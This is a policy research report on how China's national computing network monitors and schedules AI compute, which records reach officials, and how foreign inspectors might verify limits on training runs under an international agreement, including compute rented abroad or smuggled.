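Monitoring shows officials how much capacity exists and how busy it is. Scheduling, which means sending a customer's job to a particular data center, requires much deeper access because the platform has to start and stop rentals on machines that belong to someone else.

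CAICT describes how China Mobile connected its data centers in Sichuan to the provincial platform in stages. The company first assigned identifiers to its computing resources and installed a gateway that let the platform track their size and use. This "shallow" access covered more than 540 PFLOPS. The company then gave the platform "deep" access to its public cloud, letting it open and cancel rentals there. A little over ten customers had ordered compute through the resulting marketplace.

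MIIT's plan for regional nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, divides the work similarly. Companies build the marketplace, the system that connects suppliers, and the system that chooses among them. The local telecom regulator builds the systems that manage identifiers and monitor operations. The regulator is supposed to receive monitoring data in real time through the identifier gateways, so it would not have to rely on the marketplace's operator for the data.

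For an agreement, the difference between monitoring and scheduling matters more than the number of platforms. The NDA already monitors a large part of China's AI compute, but this does not give it a list of the jobs at each data center. Scheduling platforms have such lists, but only for the jobs that customers place through them.

### One job from request to bill

CAICT mentions a start-up incubated by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that used Shenzhen's platform to train a large model on machines in Guizhou. Suppose a similar company asks for 100 accelerators for ten days. The steps below follow CAICT's design for the compute internet, which existing platforms have only partly adopted.

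A job starts with a request to the platform's service center. CAICT's architecture report proposes a standard file for this request that identifies the customer and lists the chip types, memory and location the job needs. The job itself is a package of program code and the software needed to run it, and the platform gives it a task ID to track it until it ends. The request is the most informative record in the process, but it describes the job as the customer presents it, before any chip has run it.

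The platform then matches the request against the identifiers of available resources, which describe their location, speed, storage and network connection. In CAICT's design, an identifier can point to a city, a server or a single chip. Hubei's platform also lets customers prioritize cost, completion time, security, network delay or green electricity. The platform's operator ends up with a record of which data center got the job and, if the identifiers are detailed enough, which machines.

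Next, the customer's code and data travel to Guizhou. The telecom operator charges for some of these transfers by bandwidth, so it has its own record of when the data moved and how much capacity it used. That record would help an inspector confirm that a job went to Guizhou, but it wouldn't show whether a large transfer was training data, video or a backup.

While the job runs, the data center reports the job's progress and resource use to the platform. Resource use is usually measured in card-hours. A card-hour is one accelerator reserved for one hour. The start-up's job takes 24,000 card-hours.

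Card-hours are convenient for billing but do not measure how much arithmetic the chips performed. If each accelerator has a peak speed of 1 PFLOPS and runs at 40 percent of it, 24,000 card-hours come to about 3.5 × 10^22 operations. Xiamen's specification uses a Huawei card with a speed of 0.28 PFLOPS as a sample entry. Also running at 40 percent, those cards would perform just under 10^22 operations in the same number of card-hours, and 10^22 is the approval threshold in the MIRI draft. An inspector would therefore need to know the chip model and how much of its peak speed it reached before deciding whether the job needed approval.

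The last record is the bill, and its content depends on what the customer bought. Customers who rent accelerators pay by the card-hour, while those who use a finished model usually pay by the token. Some companies also sell prepaid "compute beans" that customers spend on tasks such as rendering a video. CAICT expects more customers to pay for results in this way, which would make bills less useful to an inspector, since a bill for a finished video need not mention chips.

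### Which records reach the center

Under Xiamen's specification, data centers send their hourly load data once a day. The readings cover each customer's use of accelerators, processors, memory, storage and network bandwidth. A company's entry also includes its official registration number and industry. Centers report contracts through a separate interface, which has its own list of codes for what customers do with the compute.

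The daily report has no field for individual jobs. It also lists accelerators and customers separately, without recording which customer used which card. City officials could learn that a company kept its rented chips 85 percent busy at 3 a.m., but they could not distinguish between jobs the company ran at the same time. Every report must also label its resources "public", so a company's private cluster probably falls outside the system.

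*算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026), a draft standard from Guangxi, would have platforms collect each task's type, priority and duration, and measure accelerator load at least once a minute. But the draft comes from a regional federation of e-commerce companies and is still a discussion paper. Its English title, "Clinical Auxiliary Examination Management Specifications", apparently comes from another document. The draft shows that detailed monitoring is technically ordinary, but it is weak evidence of what national agencies will demand.

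At the national level, the descriptions are vaguer:

| Record | City level, in Xiamen | National level |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and location | Reported by server and card | Collected by all the monitoring systems |
| Load | Hourly, for each customer | The NDA's platform has workload and utilization |
| Customer's name | Reported | Not mentioned for the NDA's platform |
| Individual jobs | No field in the daily report | MIIT's nodes send up scheduling data, without a published list of fields |
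| Code and training data | Not reported | Not mentioned |

MIIT's nodes could eventually give the ministry much more than load data. The node plan calls for them to collect monitoring data from suppliers, platforms, schedulers and applications, and send all of it to the national node. If the scheduling data include task IDs and job types, MIIT would have a national log of jobs that pass through the compute internet, whereas daily totals would only give it another set of utilization statistics.

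### A training run of 2 × 10^25 operations

A large training run makes these differences easier to judge. Suppose a company uses 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 1 PFLOPS, at 40 percent of peak for 60 days. There are about 5.18 million seconds in 60 days, so the run performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.18 million ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

This would be enough to train a model with 200 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. The run is somewhat more ambitious than Chinese policy targets. An official list of research tasks, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, sets a goal of at least 30 days of stable training on 10,000 cards by 2026. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has translated what appears to be the same list and says it offers subsidies and other support to companies and institutes that take on the work.

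How quickly the run would break an agreement depends on the limit. It would pass the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10^22 operations after about 42 minutes and its ban at 10^24 on the third day. It would pass Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban at 10^25 after 29 days, but would never come close to 10^27, the limit in two other proposals. A daily report like Xiamen's could therefore reveal the run in time to enforce a ban at 10^25, but would arrive too late to enforce an approval rule at 10^22.

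The records also depend on whose chips the company uses:

| Record | Chips rented through a platform | The company's own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 10,000 accelerators for 60 days | None outside the company |
| Metering | 14.4 million card-hours | Internal logs |
| Load | 1,440 hourly readings for one customer | Total load, if the site is under automated monitoring |
| Electricity | About 14.4 million kilowatt-hours | The same |
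| Bill | About 90 million yuan | None |

The electricity figure assumes one kilowatt per accelerator, and the bill assumes 150 yuan per accelerator per day, as in the voucher example.

A run of this size would be hard to overlook on any existing platform. It would take up 10 EFLOPS, more than half of the AI capacity on Shenzhen's platform when that capacity was 17 EFLOPS. By CAICT's January 2026 report, the three state telecom operators' trial networks for the compute internet had delivered a little over 16 million card-hours in total to more than 7 million users. That is about two card-hours per user, so these networks mostly served small customers. One 60-day run would have added almost 90 percent to the total.

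Those figures also suggest that the largest training runs were happening elsewhere, most likely on clusters that companies own or rent under private contracts. For such a run, Chinese officials might know only the site's capacity, load and electricity use. They could demand the company's internal logs, but they would first have to suspect that the logs contained something important.

### Why load data may not identify training

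Training a model and serving it to customers often produce different patterns of chip use. Training keeps chips working in step for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' day. The sample data in Xiamen's specification follow the second pattern, with accelerator load at 48 percent at 5 a.m. and 95 percent at 10 a.m. An official who saw load stay near 90 percent for two months would have good reason to ask about training.

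Steady chip use would still not prove that the chips are training a model. A company can also keep chips busy around the clock by processing documents in bulk, generating synthetic data or serving customers in many time zones. Some training methods also blur the distinction between training and inference. In these methods, the model generates many answers and then learns from the best ones, so much of the training run consists of inference.

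Inference on this scale is no longer unusual. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, so processing 52 trillion tokens with the 200-billion-parameter model would take as much arithmetic as training it. Over 60 days, that is about 0.9 trillion tokens a day. ByteDance's Doubao models were handling more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to a People's Daily figure that CAICT cites. The comparison is rough, because those models may be smaller and inference usually uses chips less efficiently. But a cluster of 10,000 busy accelerators could easily be a small part of an ordinary AI service.

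The same report forecasts that inference will grow from under 30 percent of demand for AI compute to over 70 percent. If it does, inspectors who treat every large, busy cluster as a possible training site will have more false alarms to investigate.

The readings are also ambiguous. Monitoring software commonly defines GPU utilization as the share of time a chip is doing something, however little arithmetic that involves. A chip can be busy 85 percent of the time and still reach only 40 percent of its peak speed. An inspector who mistook the first number for the second would calculate that the example run took 4.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the true total.

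Network traffic between chips would be better evidence, since training on many servers requires a lot of it. Xiamen collects a figure for network use, but the specification does not make clear whether this covers links between accelerators or the data center's outside connection. Hourly averages also hide the short, repeated bursts of traffic that could help identify a training run.

Power data have similar limits. Baker and colleagues list predicting how efficiently chips should run, and how much power they should use, for a given AI job and cluster as an open research problem. Until researchers can do this reliably, inspectors can use a power reading to set an upper limit on how much work a site could have done, but they may not be able to tell what the work was.

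### Telemetry as evidence for another government

Chinese platforms collect telemetry to match customers with idle machines. Small errors do little harm for this purpose, and a data center that reports inaccurate figures may only lose business. Another government verifying an agreement would need figures it could trust even if both the data center and the Chinese state had something to hide.

The first difficulty is that the data center's owner controls the measuring equipment and the software that sends the results, so a foreign inspector would have to take the owner's word for any reading. In Xiamen, centers encrypt their reports and add a code computed with a secret key that the platform also holds. The platform can use this code to check who sent a report and whether anyone altered it on the way, but not whether the original reading was accurate. Because the center and the platform both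 have the key, the code would not prove to an outsider which of them had created the report.

Scheduling platforms also cover only part of the country's computing. Suppliers join Shanghai's partner program by choice, Xiamen's format is for public resources, and platforms have no record of jobs run outside them. MIIT's automated monitoring should help officials see more capacity, but it would not by itself record what each chip did.

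A report also has no firm connection to a physical chip, because Xiamen's card IDs and the identifiers in CAICT's design are database entries. CAICT wants platforms to check that a resource is genuine and unique before registering it. This is useful for a marketplace, but Chinese organizations would carry out the check. An inspector at a data center would need a way to match each entry to a chip and to know that the chip had not since been moved or replaced.

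Standards that suit a scheduler can also be too loose for a treaty. The Guangxi draft calls for at least 98 percent accuracy in data collection and would require platforms to clean up missing, duplicate and abnormal values. An inspector would want the raw readings, because an abnormal value may be the one that needs explaining. Platforms would have to keep real-time data for only three months, so if an inspector arrived five months after the start of a 60-day run, the platform could already have deleted all the real-time data on it.

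The telemetry could still be useful if Beijing shared it. Other governments could compare it with satellite images or electricity data and ask about any differences. It could also expose honest mistakes in a declaration. But agreement between several Chinese data sets would be weak evidence of compliance, because the same state has authority over all the people who produce them.

### What would strengthen the evidence

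Other governments would need measurements that do not depend on the owner's software. Baker and colleagues reviewed the options in July 2025 and interviewed 18 experts. Each option below would address a different part of the problem.

| Measure | What it would add | What was still missing in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed power meters and other sensors | An independent estimate of how much work a site did | Sensors that both sides trust, and models that link power use to particular jobs |
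| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips, to compare with the declared job | Suitable devices, and a method to show that the cluster ran only that job |
| Recomputation of samples | A test of whether the declared code and data produce the declared results | Small computing clusters that both sides can secure, and better checks on the submitted code and data |
| Security features in chips | Activity logs from the chip itself | Designs that withstand tampering, and their adoption in leading AI chips |

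Sealed meters are the closest to existing practice, since Chinese energy inspectors already check data centers' meters. Foreign inspectors would need to examine the meters, seal them and check that they covered every supply line. The example cluster's total of 14.4 million kilowatt-hours would then set a rough upper limit on how much computing its chips had done. The inspectors still could not tell from the total whether the company had trained a model or served customers.

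Network taps could show more about what chips are used for. Inspectors could fit some versions to existing machines, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Taps would also raise serious security concerns, since the data passing between chips could reveal a company's model. MIIT's identifier gateways could not replace them, because the gateways connect a supplier's resources to a platform, while a tap would have to sit on the links between accelerators inside the data center.

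Recomputation would test the company's account directly. The company would save its code, data and intermediate results, and inspectors would rerun parts of the work on machines that both sides trusted. Over the 60 days, a separate run of 10^24 operations would take about 5 percent of the example cluster's hours. If inspectors picked 60 of the 1,440 hours at random, the probability that they would miss the separate run entirely would be about 0.95^60, or 5 percent. Checking those hours would use 600,000 card-hours, about 4 percent of the original work, which 400 similar accelerators could perform in two months.

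This calculation assumes that the undeclared work filled whole hours and that a rerun always exposes a mismatch. The second assumption is harder to meet because small differences in the order of calculations can change an AI model's output. Inspectors therefore need to distinguish harmless variation from a false declaration. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation for inference, but they list tests for deliberately misleading code and data among the unsolved problems.

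Chip-level logs would provide the most detail and tie a record to a particular piece of hardware. They would also take the longest to introduce in China, which has many chip models from several suppliers. Inspectors would have to trust the design and manufacture of each model, and owners might have to replace chips that could not meet the standard.

Governments could therefore start with sealed meters at the largest declared sites, which would reveal little about a company's models, while engineers worked on taps and recomputation. Under a loose limit such as 10^27 operations, an upper bound from a meter might be enough to rule out a violation at a site. The example cluster would need almost eight years to reach that total. It could reach a limit of 10^24 operations in three days, so inspectors enforcing that limit would need to know what the chips were doing for more than 95 percent of the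 60 days.

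## How much Chinese AI compute lies outside the network

Sealed meters and network taps help only at sites that inspectors know about. The NDA's platform monitors between 56 and 66 percent of China's official AI capacity. Somebody must have reported the rest for MIIT to count it, so it is not necessarily hidden. A bigger problem for an agreement is compute that the official total apparently leaves out, especially the chips Chinese companies use abroad. By one estimate, those chips amount to about a million H100-equivalents.

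### The coverage arithmetic

CGTN (2026), China's English-language state broadcaster, reported from a conference in April that the NDA's platform had connected 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS at the end of March. According to the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, the NDA said on August 28 that it was monitoring 1.45 million PFLOPS. It did not give a new total for the country. The table compares the 1.45 million with MIIT's totals for June and September, and counts 1 PFLOPS as one H100.

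| Monitored (NDA) | National AI capacity | Share monitored | Remainder in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,370 EFLOPS, end of March 2026 | 1,880 EFLOPS, end of March | 73% | 510,000 |
| 1,450 EFLOPS, late August 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS, end of June (MIIT) | 66% | 735,000 |
| 1,450 EFLOPS, late August 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS, end of September (MIIT) | 56% | 1.14 million |

The share in late August was between the shares in the last two rows. If capacity grew evenly over the third quarter, the total had reached about 2,450 EFLOPS by the end of August, and the platform covered 59 percent of it. People's Daily reported a similar figure, "over 60 percent", in September.

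The March figures are the most reliable pair because their total matches the 1,882 EFLOPS that MIIT had announced a week earlier, as reported by the Hong Kong financial news service ET Net. The later rows combine one agency's monitored figure with another agency's total, and the two agencies may not count the same facilities.

Even so, operators are fairly clearly installing machines faster than the NDA is connecting them. The platform gained 80 EFLOPS between March and late August, while national capacity had already grown by about 300 EFLOPS by the end of June. This could be an ordinary delay, in which case the platform's share of national capacity will recover, or much of the new capacity could belong to companies with little reason to connect.

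MIIT's claim of nationwide monitoring concerns its own China Computing Power Platform. In April, Vice Minister Zhang Yunming still described full coverage by automated monitoring as a task ahead. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) reports that in July the ministry said it was building the system on that platform. By September the ministry had announced success, but Economic Information Daily's account gives no figure for the capacity covered. UDN wrote in November that ten provincial platforms had joined and the other 21 would follow, but it was probably repeating an older official text. Without a capacity figure, the September announcement adds nothing to the table, though it does mean that a machine missing from the NDA's platform may well be on MIIT's.

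### Three meanings of "outside"

A machine can be outside the network because the NDA's platform does not monitor it, because the platform monitors it but can't send it jobs, or because no Chinese agency knows it exists.

At least 130 EFLOPS of computing capacity inside the eight hubs had no connection to the platform, so unmonitored machines are not necessarily remote or secret. CGTN reports that the hubs held more than 80 percent of capacity in March, which is at least 1,500 EFLOPS, but the platform monitored only 1,370 EFLOPS in total.

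The platform monitors far more compute than it can schedule. At the end of 2025, it monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule only 110 EFLOPS, or 7 percent of national AI capacity, according to a National Data Administration report summarized in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). This gap matters more for limits on use than for a declaration of capacity, because the most detailed job records come from scheduling, while a declaration requires only an inventory.

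Official figures cannot include compute that no agency knows about, so the only available check is to compare them with outside estimates of how many chips China has acquired.

### Whether the official total misses much

The most complete estimate is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up legal imports and Chinese production, using mostly company reports and data collected by Epoch AI, and estimates smuggled chips and remote access with simulations.

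| How Chinese users got the compute | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote access abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

The first three rows, which cover chips in China, add up to 1.8 million. The official totals were equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025 and 1.9 million at the end of March, so the estimate falls between them. This makes a very large hidden stock less likely but doesn't rule out a substantial one. The ranges are wide enough to allow for several hundred thousand more H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk counts all the chips that customers acquired, including any that have since burned out.

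The comparison also offers some evidence on whether officials count smuggled chips. If they counted none, the official total should be close to legal imports plus Chinese production, which ChinaTalk estimates at 1.36 million. The official figure for the end of 2025 was more than 200,000 higher. Operators may have reported smuggled chips along with the rest. But they may also have overstated their capacity, or ChinaTalk may have underestimated Chinese production, and the gap is well within the error of the estimate.

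陳, in *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*, relays a South China Morning Post report of a much larger discrepancy. MIIT's total for March was over 6,000 times China's capacity on the TOP500 supercomputer list, and some foreign experts suspected a "dark pool" of computing. Most of the gap arises because the TOP500 covers only machines that their owners choose to submit and uses a stricter measure of speed than MIIT does. Jack Dongarra, a Turing Award winner quoted in the article, said China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines, though at least one, LineShine, has since appeared and now tops the list. Chinese officials may know all about the machines that are left off the list and hidden from foreigners.

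### The big technology companies' own machines

There seems to be no good public estimate of how much AI compute Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* treats Chinese owners as one group, which at the end of 2025 held just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips sold worldwide in recent years. That is roughly 1 million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold. The figure excludes smuggled chips.

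These companies have little spare capacity to offer a national platform. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that the company has been short of compute for a long time. Tencent tries to match its machines to its own needs, which include training multimodal models, inference, data labeling and video processing. Its capital spending reached 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, 16 percent more than a year earlier, so its stock of machines is probably still growing.

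Chinese authorities almost certainly know where the large private sites are, since MIIT's register and local energy inspections should cover them. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (古 and 杨, 2026) reports that MIIT also counted 52 AI facilities with at least 10,000 accelerator cards each in mid-2026, or at least 520,000 cards in total. Officials probably know much less about what companies run at the private sites.

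### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

American export controls restrict shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies can legally rent the same chips in other countries. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that they can do this even in data centers in the United States. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would let American regulators restrict such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by early November.

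ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million H100-equivalents comes from a simulation that gives each known project a range of possible sizes and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. A post from May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives only bounds, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is the roughly 16 million held by American-headquartered cloud providers minus what American AI companies rent. That much capacity could be available to Chinese customers, but they likely use far less.

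The figures for individual deals are firmer. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, uses about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which are from the same generation, through a Japanese provider. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the Tencent deal comes to about 37,500 H100-equivalents. It would take 27 deals of that size to reach ChinaTalk's median. That is possible, since Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, but much of the estimate therefore rests on projects whose size is uncertain.

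Chinese authorities probably know about the largest deals, if only from the press and the companies themselves, but they do not seem to have a register of them. The NDA asks national laboratories how much compute they rent, but the main surveys of data centers cover facilities in China.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all compute in the country. It is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's median. Indictments and investigative reporting directly support a total of nearly 300,000, and Epoch assumes that much smuggling goes undetected.

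Estimates of chip smuggling into China all depend heavily on the few cases that become public. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes one smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but considered anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand plausible.

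Smugglers have to hide these chips from the United States and the countries they pass through. They don't necessarily have to hide them from China, and several pieces of evidence suggest that Chinese records contain many of them:

- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the difference consists of smuggled chips, Chinese customs officers logged the servers that contained them.
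- C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify purchases of at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips by universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026.
- Quartz reported plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in western China. Projects on that scale need official approval, so local governments probably knew what the developers wanted to build.
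- Shanghai's sample form for compute vouchers lists the H100 among the chips a customer might rent.

Chinese policy gives owners some reason to be discreet about their chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Beijing has blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, though Washington now allows its export. Data centers that take state money are supposed to use only domestic chips. An operator might therefore report a building and its total capacity but stay vague about which chips are inside. Authorities probably know about most large installations of smuggled chips, but much less about how the chips got there.

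### Military computing and small clusters

Public sources offer no usable estimate of how much AI compute China's military and security agencies have. The C4ADS findings show that some institutions with defense ties buy restricted chips, but they cover only 56 chips worth $1.7 million, too few to estimate a national total. Tan mentions at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services, but does not say how much compute they obtained.

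The military presumably keeps records of its own machines, but it is less clear whether the NDA or MIIT sees those records, since the published surveys are addressed to telecom operators, commercial data centers, state companies and laboratories. A military cluster could also be too small to noticeably affect national figures. Ten thousand H100-equivalents are 0.4 percent of MIIT's September total and far less than China adds in a month, so comparing official totals with estimates of chip supply would not reveal a cluster of that size.

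Small clusters are more likely to be unknown to the government than deliberately concealed. A company with 200 H100s falls below MIIT's registration threshold of about 250, and nobody appears to have estimated how many such clusters exist. A thousand clusters of that size would hold 200,000 H100-equivalents, or almost 8 percent of the official total. Some would still leave traces in procurement records, voucher claims or the 2025 census.

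These clusters matter mainly under strict agreements such as the MIRI draft, which would require China to find nearly all of them.

### Where companies train their most advanced models

Chinese developers rarely publish the location of their largest training runs, so most of the evidence comes from journalists and American officials. Tan concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models.

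Signal delay between Malaysia and Beijing does little harm to a large training run, because the chips exchange results mainly with other chips in the same cluster. This makes delay a weak reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese companies can use distant data centers for such runs. One of ChinaTalk's readers made the same point and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

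Chinese developers have good reasons to train on foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. In June 2025, CNAS found that only two of the Chinese models it examined had been trained on Chinese chips. Chinese chips have improved since, but Chinese executives still describe a similar split between training and inference. Fang Lei of DataCanvas told China Securities Journal that companies are exploring ways to keep top-end graphics chips for training and use others for inference. Tang said he hoped for more Chinese chips to serve Tencent's inference customers.

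The compute outside the network matters more than its share suggests, because the chips that developers most want for training are often abroad, in private clusters, or smuggled. The network's platforms have easiest access to public and state-supported centers, which are supposed to use Chinese chips.

A large training run also needs only a small part of the national total. One percent of MIIT's September figure is about 26,000 H100-equivalents. Running for 60 days at 40 percent of peak speed, they would perform 5 × 10^25 operations. Some proposals would ban training runs above 10^25 operations or a lower threshold, and this run would be five times the highest of those thresholds. Even if the NDA monitored 99 percent of official capacity, the remaining 1 percent could be used to break such an agreement.

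Deals that look small can also matter. If each of INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips equals 2.5 H100s, the cluster could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 60 days on the same assumptions, twelve times the limit in the MIRI draft. Tan argues that the chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one, which may be true of the very largest models.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that a laboratory with one million could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. The capacity the NDA does not monitor is about that large on paper, but it is divided among many owners and sites, much of it is slower chips, and most of it is probably busy with inference.

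### The Moonshot case

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, shows how one developer's compute can be spread across several countries. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he also accused the company of copying the abilities of an Anthropic model. He did not say what evidence he had, and according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

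Moonshot AI was clearly short of compute. Around the time of K3's release, it temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions so that it could serve existing users, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*.

In November, CNBC reported, citing four anonymous sources, that Moonshot had also tried to rent Blackwell chips in European data centers. According to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026), which relays the report, the talks covered clusters of 8,000 or more chips. Two sources said Moonshot mainly wanted them for inference, while a third also knew of interest in training clusters. Moonshot would have paid 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because providers feared that Washington might later ban such deals. Talks continued after the White House's accusation, but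 no source said a deal had been closed.

Eight thousand B200s would equal about 20,000 H100s, which is more AI compute than Shenzhen's scheduling platform had in 2025. Running at 40 percent of peak, they could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. Moonshot could switch such a cluster from inference to training without moving any chips, so the cluster's stated purpose would not be enough to determine whether it mattered under an agreement.

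A few days later, Bloomberg reported on documents showing that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, where Nvidia is not allowed to sell them. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). If the documents are accurate and each server holds the usual eight chips, the deal covered 256 chips. A data center that large should be in MIIT's register, but the register would not show that Moonshot was the customer.

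If all these reports are true, China's official total would include at most the servers inside China. It would leave out the Thai chips and any European ones, even though a Beijing company used them for models it sells in China.

### Which state would declare rented chips

Governments could assign rented compute to a country by where the chips are, who operates them or who uses them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2026) discusses the legal basis for the first two. A state normally has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and can also claim jurisdiction over what its companies do abroad.

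The three rules lead to different results for existing deals. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, citing the Financial Times, identifies Tencent as the main user of chips that the Japanese company Datasection owns near Osaka and of others that Datasection plans to install in Sydney.

| Chips | By location | By operator | By user |
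|---|---|---|---|
| Datasection near Osaka, used by Tencent | Japan | Japan | China |
| Datasection in Sydney, planned for Tencent | Australia | Japan | China |
| INF Tech's rented chips | Indonesia | Operator's home state | China |
| GB300s that Moonshot allegedly used | Thailand | Operator's home state | China |

The most practical rule for a chip register is that each state declares the chips on its territory. Inspectors need the host state's permission to enter a building, and counting each chip where it is located avoids counting it twice. The register in the MIRI draft also records chips' locations but not their owners. Under this rule, China would declare none of the chips in the table, and if Thailand or Indonesia did not join the agreement, no state would declare the chips there.

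A rule based on the operator would shift much of the burden to the United States. Richardson and colleagues examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that, by investment value, American companies operated 48 percent and Chinese companies 5 percent. They could not identify an operator for another 36 percent, and their data end in 2024. The rule would also miss the deals most relevant here, because Tencent and Moonshot are customers of foreign operators.

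An agreement could therefore ask the host state to declare the chips, and the user's home state to declare any large block of compute that its companies rent abroad and the training runs they carry out there. Other parties could compare the two lists. China could probably collect this information from its companies because, as Richardson and colleagues point out, both Chinese and American law can compel companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Beijing might still prefer not to declare it, since a complete list would show Washington which rentals to block.

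A harder question under a cap on national capacity is which country's limit a rented chip counts against. If chips in Osaka count against Japan's limit, Tencent can train there without using any of China's allowance. Counting them against China's limit would mean that China's total changes whenever a rental contract starts or ends. Tencent's reported contract for Sydney is easy to assign because it runs for five years, but a company that rents a cluster for two months could finish a large training run between two quarterly declarations.

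The host state may not know who the user is, either. Tencent's arrangement with Datasection reportedly goes through NowNaw, an intermediary in Tokyo, so a Japanese customer list could contain only Japanese names. Inspectors would need NowNaw's contracts or Tencent's accounts to find the Chinese user.

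## Who may see the data, and what the state uses it for

Japanese officials may not know that Tencent is the customer behind a cluster in Osaka. Chinese authorities can usually identify the customer for chips in China, but a company that gave the name to a foreign inspector without permission could break several laws. Those laws are the best evidence that the network mainly serves domestic control. There is much less evidence about what officials do with the data, because published documents mostly describe how the monitoring should work.

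### Why officials say they built it

In 2021, the NDRC and three other agencies set out the first detailed plan for the hubs in the *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*. They wanted to stop local governments from rushing to build data centers, move large sites closer to renewable energy, and strengthen China's own technology by using more server chips, operating systems and databases at scale. They also promised better protection for personal information.

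Later documents add to this list. In the 2023 action plan, MIIT and its partners link compute to "efficient social governance" and the country's major strategic needs. In an interview about the December 2023 opinions, *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024), an NDA official listed five things to coordinate: different types of compute, different regions, compute with data and algorithms, compute with green electricity, and growth with security. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) adds the goal of making China stronger in cyberspace. In its 2025 interconnection plan, MIIT tells officials to treat the work as a way to modernize their regulatory capacity. The communications industry's five-year plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), sets the goal of making the industry "secure and controllable" by 2030.

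Reporting to other governments is not among these aims. MIIT's interconnection plan comes closest, calling for China to lead on international technical standards and promote a Chinese model of interconnection abroad, but neither would give foreigners any data about Chinese sites. However, officials had no reason to plan for a compute agreement when none existed, so the omission is weak evidence of what they would do if China signed one.

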